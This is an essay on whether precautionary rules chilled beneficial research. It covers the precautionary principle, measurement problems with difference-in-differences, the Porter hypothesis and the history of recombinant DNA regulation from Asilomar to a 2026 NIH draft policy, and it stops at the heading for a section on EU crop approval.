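# When precautionary regulation of new technologies chilled beneficial research and when it did not

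## What chilling research means and how it is measured

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm, because the harm might be serious or irreversible. Governments apply it to chemicals, medicines and food, and occasionally to scientific research, sometimes at scientists' request. Critics say that it stops useful research along with dangerous research, and that scientists also drop work that nobody meant to stop. People usually mean this second kind of loss when they say that a rule has "chilled" a field. The loss is hard to measure because doing so requires estimating what scientists would have done without the rule.

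Much of the evidence comes from four cases, including recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1974 leading American biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments with it. In 1976, after a conference at Asilomar in California, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Scientists later used the same techniques to develop genetically modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Since then each crop has had to pass a safety assessment and a vote of the member states, and very few have reached European fields.

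Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed part makes pathogens more dangerous. After two laboratories made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, virologists voluntarily halted such work in 2012, and the US government paused its funding for parts of the field from 2014 to 2017. Research on human embryos has been limited more because of moral objections than fear of accidents. Since 1990, British law has forbidden scientists to grow an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can become any cell type in the body. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on them to cell lines that already existed.

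### The precautionary principle

The usual justification for such rules is the precautionary principle, which is a family of principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two official wordings. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment, holds that where damage might be serious or irreversible, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak form removes an excuse for inaction but does not oblige anyone to act. The stronger Wingspread statement, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, calls for precautionary measures even when cause and effect remain partly unproved, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under the strong form, a laboratory has to produce and pay for the evidence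 of safety before its work begins.

Under the European Union's 2000 wording, quoted in EnvJustice's *Precautionary principle* (2015), the principle applies when the science is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain and a preliminary evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effects may not meet the level of protection the EU has chosen. It therefore requires some evidence of danger, but not proof.

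The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized both strong and weak versions of the precautionary principle. Sunstein argues that a strong version, which demands regulation whenever any risk is possible, is incoherent because regulating also carries risks, so the principle would forbid both acting and not acting. A weak version is trivial, in his view, because nobody insists on absolute proof anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply to each criticism. Most real versions apply only to severe and plausible threats, so they do not forbid everything at once. Regulators have also often waited for proof of harm, as they did with asbestos, so even the weak version rules out something that people do.

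A harder disagreement, which matters more for research, is over how to count the benefits that precaution gives up. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrated it with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink from it. The harm to the animals is valued at −5 and the death of the lake at −12. Scientists hold three opinions: the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover by itself, or the lake will die whatever anyone does. In that order, treating the lake yields −5, −5 or −17, and leaving it alone yields −12, 0 or −12. A rule called maximin picks the option with the best worst case, which is to leave the lake alone. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best one available under the same opinion and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 from treating and 7 from doing nothing,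 so this rule favors treatment. Research that a restriction prevents is a forgone benefit, like the saved lake. It always counts under minimax regret, but counts under maximin only if losing it would be among the worst possible outcomes. Anyone who gives this loss any weight needs to know how much research was prevented.

### Five outcomes that debate runs together

A chilling effect is the loss of research that a rule did not forbid, caused by fear, cost or uncertainty about the rule. It is distinct from the rule's direct effect, which is the loss or delay of research that the rule did forbid or restrict. For example, if a government forbids experiments that make bird flu more transmissible, the direct effect includes a laboratory cancelling one such experiment. The chilling effect includes the same laboratory dropping a permitted vaccine study because its lawyers cannot tell whether the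 rule covers it.

The other three outcomes concern what happens to the work. In a delay, the laboratory runs its experiment later, perhaps three years later, once the government lifts the ban. In displacement, researchers shift their effort to another method or subject, as when a doctoral student turns from live virus to computer models. In offshoring, a colleague in another country does the forbidden experiment there. A single cancelled project can carry two of the five labels. For example, a forbidden experiment that moves abroad is both a direct effect at home and a case of offshoring, and the world loses little or nothing. Adding up the five outcomes as if they were separate losses would therefore count some work twice.

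The outcomes also have different policy implications. Offshoring defeats a rule meant to prevent an accident anywhere. Displacement may be what the regulator hoped for, if the new method is safer. Delay may allow time to learn about the danger, a benefit to weigh against its harms. A chilling effect is the hardest to defend because, by definition, the regulator did not decide to stop the work. It is also the hardest to detect, because a project that nobody proposed leaves no record.

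One way to measure chilling is to ask people why they cancelled research projects. A survey of European research on genetically modified crops for the European Commission found that field trials, the outdoor tests that come before approval for sale, had fallen by around 80 per cent since 1998. *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, an account from the EU's research news service, CORDIS, reports that about 22 per cent of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling projects. Cancelling a project because a rule is uncertain is a chilling effect in the strict sense. But most respondents did not give this as their main reason, and some who did may have blamed the law to avoid admitting that a project was weak.

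A rule can also stop products while sparing research, or the reverse. The European approval system for crops governs planting and sale, so a plant scientist may work in a greenhouse for years without a marketing permit. OECD figures for biotechnology as a whole show how much research and commercial activity can differ. In 2022 the EU had 21 per cent of the world's most-cited publications in biology, biomedical research and clinical medicine, against 22 per cent for the United States and 24 per cent for China. Yet over two decades it has produced about half as many biotechnology start-ups as the United States, and in 2022 American start-ups filed almost four times as many patents as European ones. Whether a study finds European biotechnology strong or weak therefore depends on whether it counts papers or companies.

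The OECD attributes part of the commercial gap to slow and fragmented regulation, citing industry studies in which approval of a modified crop takes up to six years in the EU, 1.8 years in the United States and five months in Canada. It also names venture capital, entrepreneurship culture and international competition, but does not say how much each factor contributes. Research and development are hard to separate, because field trials are partly science and partly a step toward market, and a company that expects never to sell a crop has little reason to fund the early experiments. Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* reports that multinationals and the better-funded research teams carried out about 65 per cent of the European trials surveyed, and small and medium-sized companies only 6 per cent.

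### Estimating what would have happened

To measure how many fewer papers a country published because of a rule, researchers compare what its scientists published with a counterfactual, an estimate of what they would have published without the rule. Economists often make that estimate using difference-in-differences. They measure the change over time in the restricted group and subtract the change over the same period in a group the rule did not affect. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as better instruments or a general rise in funding. Economists have applied the method to citations of American stem cell papers, for example.

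An invented example shows how comparing countries can measure chilled research and how the comparison can mislead. Two countries each publish 100 papers a year in a field, and each would have grown to 160. One then restricts the field. Its output reaches only 120, while the other country gains some of the diverted work and reaches 180.

| | Before | Later, without the rule | Later, with the rule | Effect of the rule |
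|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted country | 100 | 160 | 120 | −40 |
| Other country | 100 | 160 | 180 | +20 |
| World | 200 | 320 | 300 | −20 |

An economist who sees only the actual figures calculates (120 − 100) − (180 − 100), which is 20 − 80, or −60. This naive estimate overstates the domestic loss by 20 papers. The economist uses the other country's growth to estimate how the field would have grown without the rule, but the rule itself caused 20 papers of that growth. Those papers are therefore counted twice in the restricted country's loss, first as part of its own lower output and again as part of the growth it is compared against.

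Which of the three figures to use depends on the question. A science minister who wants to know how much research the nation lost because of the rule should use 40. Someone who cares about the progress of knowledge, or about patients who don't mind where a treatment was invented, should use 20. The figure of 60 is how far the restricted country has fallen behind its rival. That gap may matter a good deal to a government worried about competitiveness, but people often misquote it as the amount of research lost.

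The calculation rests on two assumptions, which *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) states formally. The first, parallel trends, is that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the rule. The example is constructed so that this holds. The second, no interference, is that one group's results do not depend on whether the other comes under the rule, and this fails in the example. Economists argue a great deal about parallel trends but often leave the no-interference assumption unstated, though it is strong and likely to fail in many settings.

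*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that a spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction. When research moves offshore, the gain abroad therefore makes the loss at home look larger than it was. The loss at home looks too small if the restriction also chills research abroad. Suppose that scientists in the second country fear their own government will copy the restriction, and they publish only 150 papers. The naive estimate is then 20 − 50, a loss of 30, when the restricted country has really lost 40 and the world 50.

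Butts proposes finding comparison units too far away for the spillover to reach. If a third country, untouched by the rule, had grown from 100 papers to 160, comparing each of the other two with it would give the true figures of −40 and +20. Distance could be measured by ties of trade or acquaintance instead of miles. But in a small scientific field whose members all know one another, the spillover may reach everyone.

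*Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2008), a study of tax credits for research and development (R&D) in American states, found that the credits raised research spending in the states that offered them, but that nearly all of the increase came from other states, leaving a net national effect near zero. A simple comparison of states with and without the credit would have made the policy look like a large success. The credits were subsidies, not restrictions, and companies may move research spending between states more easily than universities move laboratories overseas.

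Even a correct count of papers does not identify two of the five outcomes, delay and a shift to another subject. If the restricted country catches up ten years later, the missing 40 papers were delayed, but a count taken too early would record them as lost. The 20 papers missing from the world total may have been replaced by work in another subject, which no one counted.

### Does regulation deter innovation or redirect it?

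Economists hold two main views of how regulation affects innovation. One is that regulation deters it by diverting money from research to compliance, slowing trial and error, and leading firms to wait when future rules are uncertain. The best evidence for this view comes from a setting unrelated to dangerous science. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines French firms, which take on new duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council with a minimum budget and a health and safety committee. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size. When demand in their export markets rose for reasons outside their control, firms generally innovated more, but those just under the threshold responded much less. Using a model fitted to these patterns, the economists estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy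 by 5.7 per cent.

Firms just below the threshold in French labour law hold back on innovation because they expect the costs of crossing it, even though the law forbids no research and they do not yet bear those costs. This is one of the clearest examples in the literature that chilling effects exist. But Aghion and colleagues found the loss only among incremental patents. The most novel inventions did not suffer, apparently because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an invention large enough to justify it. A university biologist facing a biosafety committee may not reason the same way.

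The opposing view is that regulation redirects innovation and may even stimulate it. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that well-designed environmental standards prompt companies to find improvements that offset some of the cost of compliance, and sometimes all of it. They reasoned that pollution is often a sign of wasted material. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, distinguish three versions of this claim, now known as the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is that well-designed regulation spurs some innovation. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and leave the method open, do this better than prescriptive ones. The strong version is that the innovation often more than offsets the cost of compliance.

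Critics have asked why a firm would need a government to point out a profitable opportunity. Defenders answer that managers put off investments that cost money now and pay off later, or that firms underinvest because competitors would copy the results, so a common requirement can leave all of them better off. The evidence supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis better than the strong one. Ambec and colleagues report one study in which a 1 per cent rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15 per cent rise in R&D spending but no significant change in the total number of patents. Studies restricted to environmental patents do find increases. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 58 papers, also found that environmental regulation generally raises green innovation.

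Environmental rules are meant to encourage green innovation, however, and it can increase while other innovation falls. These results are therefore at least as good evidence of displacement as of stimulation. They are also harder to apply to science, because an emissions standard sets a goal and lets companies choose how to meet it, whereas a moratorium forbids a line of inquiry and sets no goal. The more a research rule resembles an emissions standard, for instance by permitting any experiment that meets a safety standard, the more we should expect it to stimulate innovation as the Porter hypothesis predicts. We should expect an outright ban to lead mainly to substitution, where a substitute exists.

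A recent discussion paper from the London School of Economics takes the argument to the scale of whole economies. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, asked why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on R&D than the United States does. They gathered data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and related R&D spending to six factors, measuring the strictness of regulation by an OECD index of product market rules. They then calculated how much of the gap between the EU and the US each factor could account for. Regulatory stringency came to 1.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.0 to +9.7, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Capital-market fragmentation came to 51 per cent, industry composition to 48 and public research spending to 34. (The shares overlap and sum to more than 100.)

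Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the claim that regulation in general explains Europe's lag, since even the top of the interval is under a tenth of the gap. It is much less relevant to precautionary rules on particular fields, because an index of product market regulation does not record whether a country permits an experiment, and total R&D spending would not change if scientists moved from a forbidden subject to a permitted one. Aghion and colleagues also warn against country-level indices of this kind, referring to those for labour law, because they correlate with many other national differences that are hard to control for.

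Tomić and Dragičević also compared patents before and after three EU measures and reported that none led to an absolute decline. Absolute decline is the wrong test, because research can grow and still be held back. In the invented example, the restricted country's output grew by a fifth but was still 40 papers lower than it would have been without the restriction. After the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, European patents in privacy technology grew by 22.6 per cent and American ones by 47.4 per cent. When Tomić and Dragičević counted only patents from international teams, European patents grew faster, by 70.9 per cent against 44.2. They read this as a loss of low-value filings and a gain in valuable ones. Their checks raised doubts about parallel trends, and the law also binds American companies that serve Europeans, so it affected the comparison group too.

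For the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the paper has only one year of later data, 2021, when the law was still a proposal. Both the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a programme of climate measures, came with large public subsidies, and the authors concede that they cannot separate the effects of the subsidies and the rules.

### Unpopular technologies

Public opinion is the main confounder in the history of precautionary regulation. Governments tend to restrict technologies that people already dislike, and people who dislike a technology do not buy its products, so a field may shrink because it lacks customers and the rule may be wrongly blamed. This violates the parallel-trends assumption of difference-in-differences. Suppose that the restricted country again goes from 100 papers to 120, and that the other goes from 100 to 160 without receiving any diverted work. Difference-in-differences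 gives a loss of 40 papers. But if public hostility alone would have held the restricted country to 130, the rule accounts for 10 of the lost papers and the hostility for 30.

The effect of regulation is hardest to separate from that of public opposition in the case of genetically modified crops. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports that European patent filings in plant biotechnology grew more slowly than American ones from 1995 onward. It suggests that the EU's moratorium on new crops slowed them, but cautions that the cause is hard to establish. The moratorium began in 1998, so it can hardly have started a gap that was already widening three years earlier, although older European rules on outdoor release might have. Consumer groups were also campaigning against the crops in that decade. According to Times Higher Education, the survey behind the figures on cancelled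 field trials also found a combination of causes, namely unclear rules, the state of the market and low public acceptance.

A product can fail because buyers refuse it, even when regulators allow it. According to National Geographic, American authorities approved Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, which carried a bacterial gene that protected it from a beetle, in 1995. It never took more than 5 per cent of the market for seed potatoes. According to Grist, farmers disliked the price, food companies worried about their customers, and McDonald's told its suppliers not to use the potato for french fries. Monsanto withdrew it after six years. If the United States had banned the potato in 1996, a later historian could easily have blamed the ban for its failure.

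Adjusting for public opinion doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rule may itself affect opinion. Shoppers who see a government treat a crop as hazardous may conclude that it is. Part of their hostility would then be an effect of the rule, and an economist who subtracts all of it would understate the rule's effect. The problem is smaller for research that has no customers, such as most laboratory work on pathogens, but even there a nervous public can influence the agencies and universities that fund it.

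## Containment levels for recombinant DNA

The restrictions on recombinant DNA grew out of an experiment that one laboratory called off. In 1970 the biochemist Paul Berg's group at Stanford University was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium, so that the bacteria would copy them. When she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread among people. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and had suspended the work by that winter.

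Several million people had already received SV40 by accident in contaminated polio vaccine. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that virologists who reviewed the evidence in 1973 saw no change in cancer rates among those vaccine recipients, though a firm answer needed a fuller study. Donald Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975 and spent the next six years on the controversy.

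According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), the suspension changed who made the next discoveries. Berg's group had joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, but nobody there put the result into a living cell. In 1972 Mertz found that a newly isolated enzyme leaves "sticky" ends where it cuts DNA, which makes pieces far easier to join. She then destroyed the molecules she had made with it. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) applied the method to plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, and in 1973 showed that bacteria would copy the joined DNA. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to clone a frog gene (get bacteria to make many copies of it). He chose frog DNA because it was much less likely to raise safety concerns.

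This is an almost pure case of displacement. Researchers were cloning genes within two years of the suspension, and with safer material, but Cohen and Boyer got the patents.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

Boyer described the plasmid result at a conference in June 1973, and the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have, and joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. It asked them to weigh carefully, but not to defer, experiments linking ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. It also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and proposed an international meeting.

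The moratorium had no legal force, but Cook-Deegan knew of no violations when he wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for the federal bioethics commission that considered human cloning in 1997. The moratorium's scope was less clear than intended. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, read the version in the journal *Nature*, which omitted a word and so appeared to ban research he had been doing for years. Such an error could easily chill permitted work, though Anderson responded by complaining to the journal.

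About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the meeting by setting aside human genetic engineering and military uses, so the discussion stayed on accidents. The scientists had to grade the danger of experiments that nobody had done, and the experiments that could have supplied the evidence were often the ones suspected of being dangerous. Working groups imagined ways altered bacteria might cause harm and matched them to precautions, though Fredrickson thought the matching was rather arbitrary.

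On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, prompted a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority said yes. Only four or five people then opposed the full statement, including James Watson, who had helped to call the moratorium, and Cohen, who would not support wording he had not seen. Within a day a new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The moratorium had lasted seven months.

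### How the guidelines worked

The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, replacing a choice between permitting and prohibiting experiments with a scale of precautions. Physical containment ran from P1, the least restrictive level, to P4, which required a maximum-security laboratory. Very few of these existed worldwide. Biological containment meant using bacteria and vectors (pieces of DNA, such as plasmids, that carry the foreign gene into the cell) that were unlikely to survive or spread if they escaped. Brenner had promoted biological containment at Asilomar, where others saw it as a way to reopen research that physical containment alone would have blocked.

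An experiment's containment level depended largely on the source of the DNA. The Asilomar working group on higher organisms was most worried about "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists insert unsorted pieces of an organism's genome. The group was especially wary of mammalian DNA, which it thought more likely to contain something that could infect people. Cloning genes taken from human cells therefore called for P4. The Asilomar scheme prohibited certain work with antibiotic resistance plasmids under any conditions then available.

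Each institution had a biohazards committee, and each project had a principal investigator who supervised safety and had to report problems in writing. Laboratories filed a memorandum of agreement with the NIH. Before anyone could use a new vector, the advisory committee had to review it and the NIH director had to certify it.

The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, so they did not bind private firms. Members of Congress had introduced two bills to extend them by March 1977, and fourteen more followed over the next few years, but none became law. Most privately funded scientists complied anyway, according to Cook-Deegan, partly because they understood that a scandal could threaten the whole field. Genentech and Eli Lilly later submitted proposals to the NIH committee voluntarily.

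The NIH did not substantively relax its guidelines until the end of 1978, after new studies had lowered estimates of the risk. It then loosened them quickly in the early 1980s. Some of Asilomar's organizers wanted to go further and make the guidelines voluntary, but Fredrickson kept them mandatory but made them less strict. By about 1982, the NIH had delegated most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

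### The race to clone the insulin gene

In 1977 several groups were competing to engineer bacteria with the gene for human insulin, which could produce large quantities of insulin for diabetics. William Rutter and Howard Goodman led one group at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert led another at Harvard. A third worked for Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson. The guidelines constrained all three groups, and each responded differently.

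At the start of 1977, the NIH had certified only two plasmids for use with mammalian DNA. The UCSF team wanted a new one, pBR322, which colleagues in Boyer's laboratory had designed to be easier to use and less likely to pass between bacteria. In mid-January the advisory committee approved it, subject to further data. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard the news through a chain of telephone calls. The NIH director had not yet certified the plasmid, but Ullrich thought the committee's approval was enough and began cloning the rat insulin gene.

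Ullrich learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February, but the team kept growing and examining the bacteria until early March, when he confirmed that he had the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after Rutter had spoken informally to a senior NIH official. The team reported that it then repeated the cloning with another plasmid, pMB9, which the NIH certified on 18 April. The team announced its success on 23 May. The breach became public only in September, when a reporter for *Science* uncovered it.

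It is doubtful whether the team really started again. In a patent suit between the University of California and Eli Lilly, a federal trial judge found that the published data came from the forbidden pBR322 experiments. The judge also found that the scientists had kept the purified DNA after destroying the bacteria and had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February. The university appealed, and the case was still open when Cook-Deegan wrote.

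The NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July, nearly six months after the committee's conditional approval. The committee met quarterly, while the competing teams were working around the clock. Tests completed in May showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available. Until certification, scientists who obeyed the guidelines had to use less effective vectors, and Cook-Deegan concludes that experiments with those vectors were technically less safe than the ones that broke the rules.

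Gilbert's group needed a P4 laboratory to clone human insulin DNA, but its home city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had banned P4 work. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that Gilbert feared delay under the city's rules and used connections through Biogen, a firm he had helped to found in 1978, to work at Porton Down, the British biological warfare research center. Moving the work offshore did not lower the level of containment, since Porton Down had a P4 laboratory. The group did not win the race to clone human insulin DNA, and according to Yi, it cloned only rat genes at Porton Down.

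Boyer preferred to avoid P4 work. In February 1977 he approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope hospital in California, about building an insulin gene from its chemical components. The guidelines were strict about natural DNA because it might carry unknown animal or viral genes into bacteria. Those restrictions did not apply to a synthetic gene, which had only the sequence its makers gave it. In December 1977 the team announced that it had made bacteria produce somatostatin, another human hormone. In September 1978 it produced human insulin.

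Genentech's choice of method freed it from the rules, not its status as a private company. Much of its early work took place in Boyer's university laboratory. Riggs later recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan." Yi argues that without Asilomar a different team might have won.

The detour worked because the new method removed the hazard the rule addressed. A rule can also lead a researcher to a worse method. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting genes into patients' cells. He proposed cutting the DNA into fragments first so that the guidelines would not apply. Cook-Deegan judges that this made the treatment arguably more dangerous and less likely to help. In 1980 Cline treated two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with recombinant DNA after telling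 them he would not. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

It is less clear whether the guidelines delayed insulin itself. UCSF had the rat insulin gene about eighteen months before Genentech made human insulin in bacteria. Without the P4 requirement, the UCSF team could have turned to the human gene at once, so a delay of a year or more is plausible. But bacteria do not always make a usable protein from a cloned gene, and the UCSF team might have been stuck on that step while Genentech caught up.

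### How long the field was held back

The best-known estimate of the total delay comes from the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who wrote in 2000, in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, that Asilomar and the NIH committee were unlikely to have set the field back "by more than 2 or 3 years at the most." Walters served three terms on the committee and knew its work well, but he had a stake in its reputation. His figure is an informed guess, since he gave no data and did not describe what he thought would have happened without the rules.

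It is at least compatible with the delays that historians have documented, most of which lasted months. These include the moratorium, the wait for pBR322, and the suspension of grants to Charles Thomas at Harvard Medical School, who had called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary. In late 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no memorandum of agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated, and found that his laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout. Harvard had the missing document but had not forwarded it. Thomas lost five months of research that the rules allowed, which makes his case close to a chilling effect in the strict sense, whereas most of the other known losses were direct effects.

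Adding up these delays would overstate the time lost, because several ran at the same time and a scientist waiting for one plasmid could do other experiments. But they may not include the largest setback, which was to work that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. Those laboratories were scarce, and universities took time to build them. A scientist who wanted to clone human genes directly could have waited more than two years, from 1976 until at least the end of 1978, when the rules were relaxed. An average for the whole field would hide the difference between such a scientist and one whose experiments qualified for P1.

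Several participants thought the burden was heavy, though none of them quantified it. Fredrickson wrote in the memoir's preface that the Asilomar rules "severely limited experimentation" and hampered efforts to find out what the risks were. Maxine Singer, who had helped start the debate in 1973, worried by early 1979 that the NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Asilomar, complained that the harshest prohibitions applied to people who worked with microorganisms. They had the most experience handling dangerous bacteria, but virologists' worries had dominated the discussion.

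Walters thought the initial caution was reasonable given what biologists knew in 1975, but that the guidelines' main defect was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them. Without one, a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Pressure from Congress and the cabinet secretary who oversaw the NIH may have slowed revision further. On this view, much of the delay came from keeping strict rules in force after the evidence had changed.

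No one is likely to replace the guess with a good measurement. A difference-in-differences study needs a group that the rule did not affect, and there was hardly one. The 1974 moratorium was international, and Walters notes that the industrialized countries also seem to have relaxed their policies roughly in parallel. Another branch of biology would make a poor comparison group, because biologists were moving into gene cloning for its promise, and the two fields would be unlikely to have grown at the same rate even without the rules. Two or three years is a reasonable rough ceiling on the delay for the field as a whole, though some experiments probably waited longer.

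### The Cambridge ordinance

Cambridge, the home of Harvard and MIT, imposed the most severe local restriction. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a populist who had long clashed with the university, read about the plan in a June newspaper article and asked why the work should be done in one of the country's most densely populated cities. That summer the city council imposed a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research, at first for three months, and appointed a board of citizens to study the hazards. Its members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

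In January 1977 the board recommended letting research go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH required. The council made the NIH guidelines binding within the city, added its own safeguards, banned P4 experiments and set up a committee to oversee the universities. It passed this ordinance under the city's public health powers, so the rules could apply to companies that took no federal money.

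The ordinance hindered university scientists first. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that it forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Until Harvard finished its P3 laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or further away. The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, acknowledged that many of them felt severely handicapped, but was unsympathetic. He said that scientists who lacked safe enough organisms had "a motivation to create them," which is essentially the Porter hypothesis that strict regulation can spur innovation.

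Scheffler argues that the ordinance later helped the biotechnology industry. Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world, and by 2024 ninety of its communities regulated recombinant DNA. In Scheffler's account, companies came to value local rules because they made the reaction of neighbors and officials more predictable. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that this predictability mattered to lenders. Venture capitalists would pay for a discovery, but a bank financing a factory wanted to know whether the company would still have its permits and sewer access in ten years.

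Biogen's choice of site provides some of the best evidence. When the company looked for an American laboratory in 1980, an investor warned that the Cambridge committee would limit its activities, but its American scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard or MIT. A vice president then compared locations and found that neighboring Somerville had no suitable building and that officials in nearby Malden had doubts about the work. Cambridge's rules were stricter, but the vice president wrote that the battle there "has been fought."

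Biogen even helped to restore the rules. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and a letter of inquiry from the company exposed the mistake. Biogen then negotiated a new version, which the council passed in April 1981 by eight votes to one. The company accepted inspections and health monitoring. In return, it avoided a full annual public review of its permit, which could have shut down an expensive laboratory at short notice.

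The Genetics Institute, founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, first tried cities that had no rules on recombinant DNA, which exposed it to delay and the risk of a sudden ban. In early 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville attended a meeting about its proposed laboratory. The city refused a permit and considered banning the research, so the company gave up on the site. It then tried Boston, where hundreds of people came to hearings and the city passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The company opened a laboratory there but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

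Firms may instead have chosen Cambridge for its universities. Biogen's documents show that the company wanted to be near Harvard and MIT before it began to compare local rules. Ptashne and the other scientists who founded the Genetics Institute also wanted a site within about 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. Proximity to the universities can explain why the firms chose the Boston area, while settled rules help to explain why they chose Cambridge over its neighbors. Cambridge also had acres of empty land that it had cleared in the 1960s for a NASA center that was never built, and a state limit on residential property taxes in 1980 gave the city a new reason to welcome companies. The Genetics Institute also had a reason unrelated to regulation to leave its Boston site, which had no room for manufacturing.

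California is a harder test for Scheffler's argument. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville for a similar reason. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that the city would not enforce them. The San Francisco area also became a major center of biotechnology, which shows that strict local rules were not necessary for a cluster to form. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed California's rapid early growth to looser regulation.

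The evidence that Cambridge's ordinance drew firms to the region is thin, and the later spread of ordinances around Boston adds little to it, because some of that regulation resulted from the industry's growth. Once Biogen was paying taxes, other towns had reason to copy Cambridge in the hope of attracting companies, and the industry's association came to favor such rules. There is better evidence that strict rules did not drive firms away once the rules were clear, and that firms already committed to the area preferred them to an unpredictable fight with the neighbors.

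### The 2026 draft policy

Later versions of the 1976 guidelines are still in use, and they now cover synthetic as well as recombinant DNA, so using synthetic DNA, as Genentech did, would no longer avoid them. On 19 August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft biosafety policy based on the hazard of the research rather than the technique used. It would cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells or organisms, or toxins and prions. The policy would therefore apply to a study of an unmodified dangerous bacterium, but it would not apply to a study just because it involved genetic modification, and it would exclude modified plants.

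The NIH says the change would remove red tape for low-risk work. Oversight would fall to the federal government, the institution or the investigator, depending on the risk. The draft would also move some material, including the classification of microbes into risk groups and the detailed precautions for some dangerous influenza viruses, from the main rules into supplementary guidance. Guidance is usually easier to update than a formal policy, which could speed up the revisions that Walters criticized as slow, but it may also be easier to weaken. The NIH asked whether it should keep the risk groups as a starting point or rely on biosafety levels, the modern counterpart of P1 to P4.

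Public comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the NIH publishes a final version. It would apply to all covered research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects the NIH does not fund. It would not apply to companies and institutes that take no NIH money, just as the 1976 rules did not apply to private firms. The NIH has asked how it could encourage them to comply voluntarily.

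## Approval rules for genetically modified crops in the European Union

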